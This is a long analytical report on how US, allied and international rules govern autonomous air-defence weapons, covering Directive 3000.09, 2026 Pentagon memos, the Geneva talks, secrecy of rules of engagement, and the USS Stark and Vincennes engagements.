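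The exemption is harder to justify for uncrewed vehicles. A missile that a ship's defences fail to stop can kill the crew, which is a strong argument for a quick automatic reply, whereas a missed attack on an empty drone usually costs only money. By the earlier calculation, firing should require more evidence when a missed attack would do less harm, so weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles arguably need more scrutiny than a ship's gun. There are exceptions, such as an uncrewed boat whose sensors protect a crewed ship nearby.

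Exempt weapons still have to pass the legal review, the ordinary purchasing process and realistic tests, and they must allow for human judgement. Pentagon purchasing rules must also require a record of why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Combatant commanders need the senior officials' approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If a commander set the harbour battery to search for lorries carrying missile launchers and attack them automatically, the exemption for local defence would no longer apply.

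The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver covers only that review, so the requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review still apply. The waiver clause sets no expiry date and does not define urgency.

### When does a software update count?

After a software update, the senior officials must approve a weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A new way of telling drones from aircraft might require new approval, but somebody has to judge whether the difference is substantial.

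The testing rules are stricter and apply to exempt weapons too. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate checks to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests for each new "operating state", such as a mode in which the battery fires automatically at drones but not at aircraft. It can also order the whole system to be retested if an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another. For example, an update might make a battery switch to automatic mode when it loses contact with headquarters, when previously it would have stopped firing. That switch could be more dangerous than either mode, even though both modes existed before the update.

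How much testing is enough depends on the error rate that testers want to rule out. If an update makes the system misclassify a harmless track with probability r, the chance of seeing no error in n independent trials is

(1 − r)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below r, testers need about 3/r trials without a mistake. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials. In the earlier example of the possible airliner, an alarm alone justified firing only if the false alarm rate was no higher than about 1 in 3,000. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 9,000 trials without a false alarm.

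Engineers can test the new software by replaying recorded radar tracks through it, since they cannot fly 9,000 airliners past a missile battery. The directive calls for automated tools and simulation whenever feasible. However, recorded tracks are not really independent, because the same airline flies the same route every morning, and a month of them may not include one airliner with a failed transponder.

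MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a newer rule, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated code change to functions that matter for safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the code and must record which AI models they used. This review catches some faults before testing, but it cannot show how the finished system will behave over a particular harbour.

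The directive also safeguards the crew's own settings, though less obviously, by requiring combatant commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and certification. If the harbour battery had been tested only with the original speed and height limits, a commander could decide that the crew's looser limits fell outside the tested use and send them back for checks. That would work only if the test report listed the original limits and someone at headquarters compared them with the crew's settings.

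A reviewer of the rules of engagement could make that comparison before requesting a measure and during the operation. The sample measure for the harbour already suspends automatic mode after a software change or an unexplained shot, and the staff could add a change in the airport's approach path as a third reason to suspend it.

### Has the Pentagon dropped the human-judgement requirement?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a Pentagon memo on AI, which Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. The memo, issued by the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement. It therefore did not expressly repeal the requirement, and Human Rights Watch's claim is largely an inference.

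Later events also suggest that Hegseth had not abandoned the 2023 directive. In June, AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described it as current and quoted the phrase about human judgement. The same month, the President ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would have made little sense if Hegseth had already abandoned it.

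But Human Rights Watch had reasons to worry. The memo instructs the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It requires officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth said that barriers in testing now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University, a US Air Force institution.

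Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. But the directive gives the Deputy Secretary the power to waive senior review, and the memo does not explain how that power relates to the board's. The memo also requires the Pentagon's chief AI officer to bring existing AI guidance into line with it. The directive belongs to the policy office, however, and whether it counts as "AI guidance" is debatable. The memo did more to weaken the directive's protection against future exceptions than to change its text.

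The President's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is dated 5 June. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version of the directive, which he must then review every year. Later in September, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* relayed a Washington Post report that officials were still revising the 2023 text. No replacement has become public, so the 2023 directive appears to remain in force, although it may not last long.

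The memorandum contains some clues about what will replace it. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllability" means that someone can monitor a system and correct it as needed. Suppliers must not be able to alter an AI system materially without the government's knowledge and approval, so commanders should at least know when a supplier has updated their software. The memorandum does not include the phrase about human judgement. In their assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

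A new directive could keep the old phrase and still change a lot, for example by widening the exemption or letting a lower official approve weapons. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has already moved in that direction, with a new chapter in which AI would start actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Ten days for a counter-drone review

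Hegseth has gone further with defences against drones. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo to speed up their approval. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the required information. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues.

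The memo also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected copy instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The correction also removed the deputy's role in coordinating a further review before fielding.

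Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base without a working defence is in danger too. Suppose a base expects a damaging drone attack once every 500 days, and a new gun would stop half of such attacks. Delaying the gun by 20 days would then let an expected 0.02 more attacks succeed. If those 20 days of testing had a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault, and the fault had a 30 per cent chance of causing an equally damaging accident, the tests would prevent an expected 0.03 accidents, so the base should wait. If attacks came every 50 days, the delay would let an expected 0.2 more attacks succeed, and the base should take the gun at once.

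The memo's paperwork requirements encourage reviewers to approve. An official who refuses must explain the refusal in writing and have it recorded as a risk, while ExecutiveGov's summary mentions no equal duty for an official who approves too early. Someone reviewing the gun for the quieter base might approve it to avoid the argument. Recording the tests that each interim approval postponed, and the faults those tests later found, would make the incentives more even.

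Ten days may be enough to review a radio jammer that lawyers have seen before, but it is less likely to be enough for an automatic gun with new recognition software, unless the "required information" includes test results. The ten days start only when that information arrives, so a careful lawyer could protect the review by insisting on error rates measured in surroundings like those of the base. Approvers must also draw on other services' clearances for the same use. This saves work, but a result from an empty range needs to be reviewed again before a base near an airport relies on it.

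The Pentagon says the memo does not change the rules on operational use. The memo determines how soon a base gets the gun. A crew's permission to fire still comes from the rules of engagement or, on land in the United States, from the rules for the use of force. In January, the task force had already given commanders of US bases more authority to detect, assess and respond to drones, ExecutiveGov reports. Faster approval will make the rules of engagement more important, because crews will have to apply them to weapons with a shorter testing record.

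### What the Senate would put into law

Congress could remove some of the uncertainty by writing the directive into law, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. Most of them came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

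The draft would write both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. It would also require systems to have operator supervision, a way to stop an engagement, a fail-safe that returns control to people, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help an investigator tell whether the harbour battery fired because of a false radar reading or because its crew had set a loose height limit. A separate repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which are far more common than accidents and could reveal a bad setting before it kills anyone.

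The committee's draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee was not trying to slow the Pentagon down. Much of the framework would depend on the operational test office. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make a statutory duty to test hard to meet.

As of the Arms Control Association's July/August issue, the provisions were still a committee draft. To become binding law, they would have to pass the full Senate, survive negotiations with the House of Representatives and get the President's signature.

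### Britain and Australia

Both countries have joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. Their policies on autonomy are less specific than the American directive. According to an article on The Cove that compares the wording, Britain's November 2024 military rules on AI require "appropriate human oversight", and its broader policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Under each of these policies, someone still has to make the difficult decision about what is appropriate.

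Enemark, a professor at the University of Southampton, suggests a more demanding test in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. He told a House of Lords committee that control is meaningful if people control the critical functions in time to affect the outcome, do not trust the machine too much, and can fairly be blamed. The design should secure that control, he argues, because people can too easily give it away if they can hand a critical function to the machine by flicking a switch.

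Nearly every defence with an automatic mode has such a switch. Removing it could make matters worse, because a ship's crew would have to choose between a gun that is always automatic and one too slow to stop a fast missile. The switch lets them keep a person in charge on an ordinary day. Enemark's objection applies better to who may use the switch and how long it stays on, which the rules of engagement can control.

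Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires AI to be used lawfully, in line with a set of values and under "proportionate controls". It commits the armed forces to a legal review, known as an Article 36 review, when they acquire a weapon. According to an article in The Cove, scholars are still debating whether the armed forces should repeat this review for AI tools that recommend targets when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. The article proposes a rule that would trigger a repeat review.

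It also suggests that a unit could decide by itself to have staff flag any recommendation from a recently updated model. The flag would not stop a strike, but the unit would have to keep fuller records and could have to review the strike afterwards. This suits a targeting cell with ninety seconds to decide, but a missile battery with six seconds would need to do the check before the shift began.

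Working with allies complicates the Australian review further. The article argues that, in practice, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into its tool. If an American company updates an American targeting system that Australians also use, American reviewers may decide the change is too small to matter. Australia would still need enough technical detail to reach its own conclusion, because Article 36 places the duty on each state separately.

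### What Geneva has decided so far

A new treaty would give the lawyers in all these countries another rule to test weapons against. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but did not start treaty negotiations. Anews reports that the group may also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

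The proposals that matter most for air defence would limit how an autonomous weapon operates. The expert group's 2023 report advised states to limit, where necessary, the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The measure for the harbour battery already limits targets, area and hours, but not scale. Its drafters could limit scale by, for example, requiring the crew to approve any shots after the first eight interceptors, so that a fault couldn't empty every launcher.

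Limits on duration fit some defences better than others. The longer a drone flies in search of targets, the more likely it is to meet something unexpected. A ship's gun may have to stay ready for weeks, and switching it off after six hours would leave the crew exposed. A limit could instead require the captain to renew the permission on every watch, which would keep the gun running but make someone look at the settings again.

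The experts' working description does not depend on a weapon's purpose, so it can cover an automatic missile defence, but that does not make the defence unlawful. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable. A battery that fires only at missiles could comply with both prohibitions. Compliance would be harder to judge for a battery that also fires automatically at crewed aircraft, because these are military objects with people inside.

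Some safeguards were deleted before the November conference. On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours pressing for changes, according to the Washington Post, which cited three people familiar with the closed session. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account, also relays the report. The deletions included requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The accounts do not list the limits on target, area, duration and scale among the deletions.

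For air defence, losing the requirement for predictability matters more than losing the human check. A person with six seconds often cannot verify a missile properly, and a rule that required it could ban useful defences or encourage crews to approve targets without looking. But letting the machine fire is reasonable only if its behaviour is predictable. If a commander cannot foresee which tracks will meet the criteria, reviewing the weapon beforehand and limiting the area achieve little.

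Supporters of binding rules argue that voluntary ones will not hold when a war begins. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the Red Cross, told the Washington Post that treaties such as those on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines have changed how states use weapons. In October, 163 states backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on weapons that kill without a person giving the final order. Such a ban could cover a Patriot in automatic mode unless the drafters made an exception for defence.

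The United States was among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that Washington rejected a "globalist" scheme to control AI. Some US military lawyers have made a more practical argument, that existing law and sound command arrangements already control these weapons. According to the White House memorandum, America's rivals use AI with little regard for human oversight. If so, a treaty would mostly restrain states that are already careful.

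That argument is weaker for a battery guarding a harbour than for a drone searching enemy territory. Requiring the battery's owner to know how its software behaves, and to keep automatic fire within a stated area, would give an enemy little advantage. Most of the added work would be testing and record-keeping. Requiring a person to approve every shot could help an enemy more, because the enemy could exploit the delay with a faster missile or a larger raid.

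The two-year mandate leaves opponents of a binding protocol in a strong position, because the convention's members decide by consensus and a single objection can block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said the path to such a protocol was "still open". Article 36 continues to bind the states that have joined Additional Protocol I, and they can apply stricter standards in their own reviews without waiting for agreement in Geneva.

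## What is published and what is withheld?

The law on weapons reviews and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy are public, but governments withhold the settings a missile battery is currently using. They generally release less of a document the more directly it deals with the decision to fire.

| American document | Status |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Public |
| Standing rules: basic text, core definitions, drafting process, force at home | Unclassified and released |
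| Standing rules: air, sea and land operations, list of supplemental measures | Secret or confidential, with some passages released |
| Joint targeting doctrine | 2018 edition public, 2026 edition unclassified but unreleased |
| Supplemental measures for a mission | At least confidential |
| A battery's firing criteria | Normally secret |

### What the 2023 release shows

The US standing rules of June 2005 are classified secret as a whole, and the Joint Staff's index of directives still listed them as secret in January 2026. Several parts are unclassified for practical reasons. American officers need to show allies Enclosure A and show police forces Enclosure L, which covers the use of force inside the United States. The drafters also told staffs to classify rules of engagement at the lowest possible level, because a rule classified too highly may not reach the soldiers who have to follow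 it.

The public copy exists because John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents called The Black Vault, asked for it in June 2022. The Department of Defense replied 14 months later with 140 pages. It withheld parts of them under the exemption for classified information, saying they concerned military plans, weapons or operations.

In the enclosure on air operations, the censors left in a list of things to consider before firing on an airborne object in self-defence. The object may be hard to identify. It may be a drone, or a civilian aircraft, which has special protection. It may be in distress, lost, hijacked, or carrying a defector who needs safe passage. The public text requires US forces to identify unknown aircraft by any means available and, when feasible, to send a fighter for a closer look. The fighter pilot should try not to startle the people on the unknown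 aircraft.

The censors removed the examples of behaviour that would show an aircraft's hostile intent. They also cut two of the most important sentences after their opening words: "Aircrews may engage an airborne object" and "Area air defense commanders may direct engagement when". The enclosure on sea operations has a separate test for when a missile-carrying aircraft may be showing hostile intent, but the sentence is cut off before it gives the test.

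Suppose the pilot of the airliner with the failed transponder, in the earlier harbour example, had read the release. The pilot would know that an American officer ought to consider whether the aircraft was in distress, but would not know whether descending towards a naval base counted as a sign of attack. If the battery fired, the passengers' families could argue that its crew had ignored a factor on the public list, but not that the crew had misread the withheld list, because the families would never have seen it.

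The missing examples may be of limited use to an attacker. No list of actions defines hostile intent in every case, so an attacker who avoided everything on this one could still be fired on. The list could still help the attacker avoid the most obvious warning signs, which is a reasonable argument for withholding it, though a weaker one than for withholding a battery's exact settings.

Officials applied some of the secrecy unevenly. Under the standing rules, a supplemental measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified alone but confidential together, so an enemy who hears "257" on the radio cannot tell what the ships have been ordered to do. But the released sample messages give several numbers with their meanings, including 257 and its 50-mile limit.

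The classified enclosures are marked for declassification on 30 June 2030, 25 years after the rules came out, although officials may be able to postpone this. Even a complete copy of the rules would not contain the regional orders, the measures for current missions or the criteria in a battery's software.

### Unclassified but unreleased

The Pentagon can also keep a document from the public without classifying it. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed it in June, in a report carried by NDTV. The only public edition dates from 2018, although the Pentagon also revised the doctrine in September 2024.

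A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." Its drafters write that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." Elsewhere they warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and they hold commanders responsible for obeying the law and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools those commanders use.

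A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revisions came from a process lasting several years.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not require a person in the loop. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive calls that requirement a myth. The Pentagon may well keep a person in the loop today, but it could stop without changing the directive.

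Without definitions, it is also unclear whether the reply covers air defence. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without anyone's approval, so the official's statement can be accurate only if the gun's software does not count as "AI" or if the official was not thinking of such weapons.

Some of the doctrine is public. The Air Force released its own targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), it includes 50 revised definitions from the joint doctrine and adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. The Air Force is also revising its counterair doctrine, last updated in June 2023. That document will matter more to a missile battery because it covers defence against aircraft and missiles, while targeting doctrine is mainly about planning attacks.

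Another targeting document has become more secret. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, publicised a 230-page Pentagon manual on how to identify and approve targets. The manual was unclassified, though meant only for official use. The January 2026 index lists its successor as confidential. The Pentagon may have added sensitive material since, but readers now have less information about how American forces check a target than they did ten years ago.

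### What other governments publish

NATO and Britain publish their general principles on human judgement and military AI, including the phrases that The Cove compares. Neither routinely publishes the rules of engagement for its operations. British ministers usually decline to discuss the details in Parliament, and the compendium from which British staffs draw their rules is not public.

NATO has sometimes released part of an order to publicise a change. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded its forces in Afghanistan, published extracts from a classified directive that limited air strikes on houses. He wanted Afghans to know that his troops had orders to protect them. Some soldiers complained that Taliban fighters sheltered in houses because they knew about the limits. The fighters could also have learned about the limits by watching which houses aircraft did not strike, so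 it is hard to say how much they learned from the published extracts.

Israel keeps its rules of engagement secret but has described some of them in court. In 2018 human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to stop soldiers from firing live rounds at protesters along the Gaza border. The government outlined the rules and offered to show the judges classified material without the groups present. The groups objected, and the court upheld the rules. That case was about soldiers with rifles, and Israel has published less about the rules for its automated defences. It has described how Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land, but not the safety margins its commanders choose.

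Sweden publishes more of its rules than most countries. A public ordinance of 1982 sets out how Swedish forces are to treat foreign warships and military aircraft that enter the country's territory in peacetime, and when those forces may use weapons. The ordinance gives only the outline of the rules, and the settings of Swedish missile batteries are not public.

A German law of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an airliner that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. Because this rule was public, a group of frequent flyers, including a pilot, could challenge it. If it had been in a secret order, they might never have known about it. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rule, holding that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

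### What legislatures and courts can see

The US Congress receives more information than the public does. A 2023 law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to explain the change. The President has ordered the Pentagon to replace the 2023 version of the directive, so it will have to explain the new version to the committees. A 2024 law also requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

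The duties to report changes to the directive and approvals of new weapons do not cover a battery's settings, so a crew can loosen its speed limit for targets without either duty applying. Most automatic defences are probably exempt from senior review, so a report that lists only reviewed weapons could leave out the ones that fire automatically most often.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require autonomous systems to comply with the rules of engagement, according to the Arms Control Association. That would make secret rules part of a public legal standard, so only people with security clearances could check whether a system met it.

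Some legislators and campaigners want more disclosure. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find important gaps in Congress's efforts to regulate military AI. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what legislators should ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. On air defence, legislators could usefully ask who last changed the automatic settings at each base, and how many civilian aircraft would have matched those settings in the past month.

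The German parliament votes on most armed deployments abroad, using a public text that describes the mission, its area and the forces' powers. The detailed rules of engagement stay secret. Legislators can therefore debate whether to send a missile battery, but they cannot publicly debate what evidence is required before it fires.

Courts rarely examine the rules of engagement. After the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the US government and the makers of the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could hear such a case, but that American law barred claims arising from combat. The case never went to trial, where the ship's rules might have become public.

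Inquiries have revealed more, usually after someone has died. The US Navy published a censored version of its investigation into the Vincennes within two months. In 2004 the British defence ministry published its findings on an RAF Tornado that a Patriot battery had shot down near the Iraqi border a year earlier. The investigators listed the battery's classification criteria and its rules of engagement among the contributory factors, and discussed the flaw publicly without publishing the criteria in full.

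### Warnings to pilots and sailors

Governments use notices to airmen and notices to mariners to tell pilots and ships' captains how to avoid looking like attackers. The US standing rules advise publishing such a notice, if appropriate, before US ships begin to stop and search vessels in an area.

Some notices give specific distances. In January 1984 the US Navy asked pilots in and around the Persian Gulf to stay at least five nautical miles from its ships when flying below 2,000 feet, unless they were using a nearby airport. Pilots who came closer were to make contact on an emergency frequency. In May 2020 the Navy warned that it might treat armed vessels within 100 metres of its ships in the region as a threat. A US official told reporters that the warning did not change the rules of engagement.

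These numbers gave an attacker little help, because in the 1980s an aircraft with anti-ship missiles could fire from far more than five miles away. But a helicopter pilot flying to an oil platform could use them to plan a route that stayed outside that distance.

A notice works only if people receive it and can act on it. Many fishermen do not read notices to mariners, and an airliner's crew cannot hear a call on a military frequency. The Navy issued a broader warning to aircraft in September 1987, but it did not prevent the loss of the Iranian airliner ten months later.

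A published notice also does not show the limits of the secret rules. In April 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain announced a 200-mile exclusion zone around the islands. It also warned Argentina that it might respond to threats elsewhere. On 2 May ministers changed the rules of engagement to allow attacks on Argentine warships outside the zone, and a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano there, killing 323 people. A notice about an automated battery should therefore state whether it covers everywhere the battery may fire or only the area of greatest risk.

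### Would published thresholds help an attacker?

Militaries keep thresholds secret mainly because an opponent who knew them could stay just inside them. How much this would help the opponent depends on the threshold. Suppose the owner of the harbour battery published all five of its original criteria for automatic fire.

An attacker who knew the height and speed limits for automatic fire could avoid it, but would lose some surprise. The radar would detect a missile at 110 metres, just above the maximum height, from about 69 kilometres away, compared with 38 for a missile at 8 metres. At 300 metres a second, that would give the crew about 105 more seconds to approve the shot by hand. Slowing the missile to just under the minimum speed of 250 metres a second would instead give them about 22 more seconds.

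An attacker who knew the corridor for returning friendly aircraft could send a missile along it with only a short detour. An attacker who knew the course limit could aim the missile 3 kilometres wide of the harbour, outside the 2-kilometre limit, and turn it at the last moment. Knowing that the system requires a friendly reply would help an attacker very little, since they would still need the codes. So the owner has a strong case for hiding the corridor and the course limit, and a weaker one for hiding the height.

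Publishing the criteria would also make it easier for an opponent to plan how to provoke a shot. It might send cheap drones that just meet the criteria to use up the battery's interceptors, or send an unarmed aircraft so that it could film the battery destroying something harmless.

An opponent can eventually discover a secret setting by testing it. If the opponent knows that a speed threshold lies between 200 and 300 metres a second, one flight at 250 can halve the range, provided the opponent can see whether the battery reacted automatically. Five flights, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it to about 3 metres a second. The opponent may lose an aircraft on each flight, and has to start again if the crew changes the setting. Changing settings often may therefore protect a battery better than keeping them secret, although each change needs its own safety check.

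One argument for publishing the rules is that they would warn people who have no wish to test the battery. A private pilot who does not know that flying low and fast towards a port looks hostile has no reason to avoid it. Secrecy also hides mistakes. If the harbour crew loosens its settings so far that the battery would fire automatically on an airliner, nobody outside the base can object until it shoots one down. And if only officials know the rule, they can say after an accident that the crew followed it, and nobody else can check.

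Publishing the rules can also prevent a clash with an opponent who wants to avoid one. If a patrol aircraft's crew know how close they can safely fly to a ship, they are less likely to alarm its crew by accident. But an opponent may suspect that the published rule differs from the real one.

### Publishing some of it

Governments could publish the process and keep the numbers secret. The United States already does much of this through Directive 3000.09 and the unclassified enclosures. Outsiders can see who should approve a weapon or a supplemental measure and can ask whether those people did so, but they cannot spot a bad setting. Publishing a text also does not prevent misunderstanding. According to the War on the Rocks article, campaigners believed that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials thought that the directive banned them.

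Publishing a safe boundary well away from the real threshold, as the Navy did in 1984, is better for civilians. The harbour's owner could ask civil aircraft within 30 kilometres to stay above 600 metres, except on the airport's approach path, and to answer calls on the emergency frequency. Pilots would know how to stay safe, and an attacker would learn only that the real height limit was somewhere below 600 metres. A missile flying at 600 metres to pass as a civil aircraft would in principle be visible from about 127 kilometres. The defenders would have to watch the approach path more closely, because an attacker could use it too.

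Delayed release reveals less that is still sensitive, but it often comes too late for the people affected. Under the 25-year delay on the American rules, someone whose relative died in 2005 would wait until 2030 to read them. A single delay for every document also makes little sense. Permission to use automatic mode for one night may be harmless to publish after a few years, while the flight profile a battery uses to recognise a missile may stay sensitive for as long as either weapon is in service. After a civilian death, a government could change the setting at once and then publish the old one, unless other batteries still relied on it.

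Reviewers with security clearances could examine current settings without publishing them. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a precedent, reading secret material and publishing reports on how the laws work. A reviewer of air defences could replay a month of recorded traffic through the harbour battery's software and report how many civilian aircraft it would have fired on. That number would help an attacker far less than the settings would.

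The public would still have to trust the reviewer, and the Israeli case shows why people may refuse. The petitioners would have had no chance to answer evidence that only the judges could see. A reviewer would be more credible if someone outside the defence ministry appointed them and they could choose which bases to inspect and publish the findings without the ministry's approval. The reviewer would also need engineers, since a judge or a retired admiral could read every order at the harbour and still miss a height limit in the software.

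## What went wrong in past engagements, and could operators have prevented it?

Official inquiries are the best public evidence of how rules of engagement work under pressure. But most of the investigators belonged to the armed force they were investigating, and censors have removed much of what they wrote about the rules.

The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite errors within 14 months. The crew of USS Stark did not fire on a jet that attacked their ship, and the crew of USS Vincennes fired on an airliner.

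### USS Stark: the missed threat

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1987, and Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships serving Iran. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, a frigate patrolling in international waters, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out, reconstructs the last minutes before the missiles hit from logs, testimony and radio recordings.

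| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:01 | Stark's radar picks up the jet |
| 21:03 | With the jet 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asks to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship at about 32 miles, and nobody in the combat centre notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile. The tactical action officer notices the turn and has someone call the captain, who does not answer |
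| 21:08 | The crew sends two radio warnings, and the jet fires its second missile |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The rules of engagement allowed Stark's crew to defend the ship. They made its defence the commander's responsibility and stated: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." If an aircraft ignored the radio, the crew had to try another way to get its attention. Staff officers had also warned the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a real danger. Sharp, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, judged the rules sufficient for Stark to warn the jet and defend herself.

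Several people who should have applied the rules were not at their posts. The captain had gone to his cabin, and nobody told him the radar had found the jet. The technician who operated a fire-control radar and the Phalanx gun had left for the toilet at about 20:50. The second-in-command had come in to discuss administrative matters and was sitting at the weapons console when another officer needed it. A lookout reported the incoming missile, but the message did not reach the tactical action officer.

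The Phalanx gun stayed in stand-by throughout. A week after the attack, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that the rules justified the captain in keeping the gun on "remote-manual", but Sharp found that the crew had not even switched it to manual. Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship, because the gun was near the stern, the missiles came from ahead on the port side, and the crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear shot.

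The crew had some reason to expect the jet to fly past. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. By the rule used earlier for software trials, 330 flights without such an attack suggest a chance of less than about 1 per cent on any one flight. That was far too low to justify shooting the jet down, but even a 1 per cent chance was reason enough to send a warning, turn the ship and man the gun, because those steps had almost no drawbacks. Whether the Iraqi pilot would have heeded a warning at 21:03 is unknown.

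Sharp blamed serious failures of command and concluded that the Stark's combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The captain and the weapons officer were reprimanded and left the Navy, according to the newspaper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

### USS Vincennes: the wrong shot

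The Pentagon revised the rules after the attack on Stark. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revision clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and emphasised that they need not wait for someone to shoot at them. Under Stark's rules, ships were already not expected to absorb a first attack, so the revision seems to have changed the emphasis more than what commanders were allowed to do. The published reports omit most of the wording of both versions, so the change may have been larger.

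On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship launched two missiles at the airliner, and all 290 people aboard died. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key, so the launch was not automatic. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode but had "hold fire" on.

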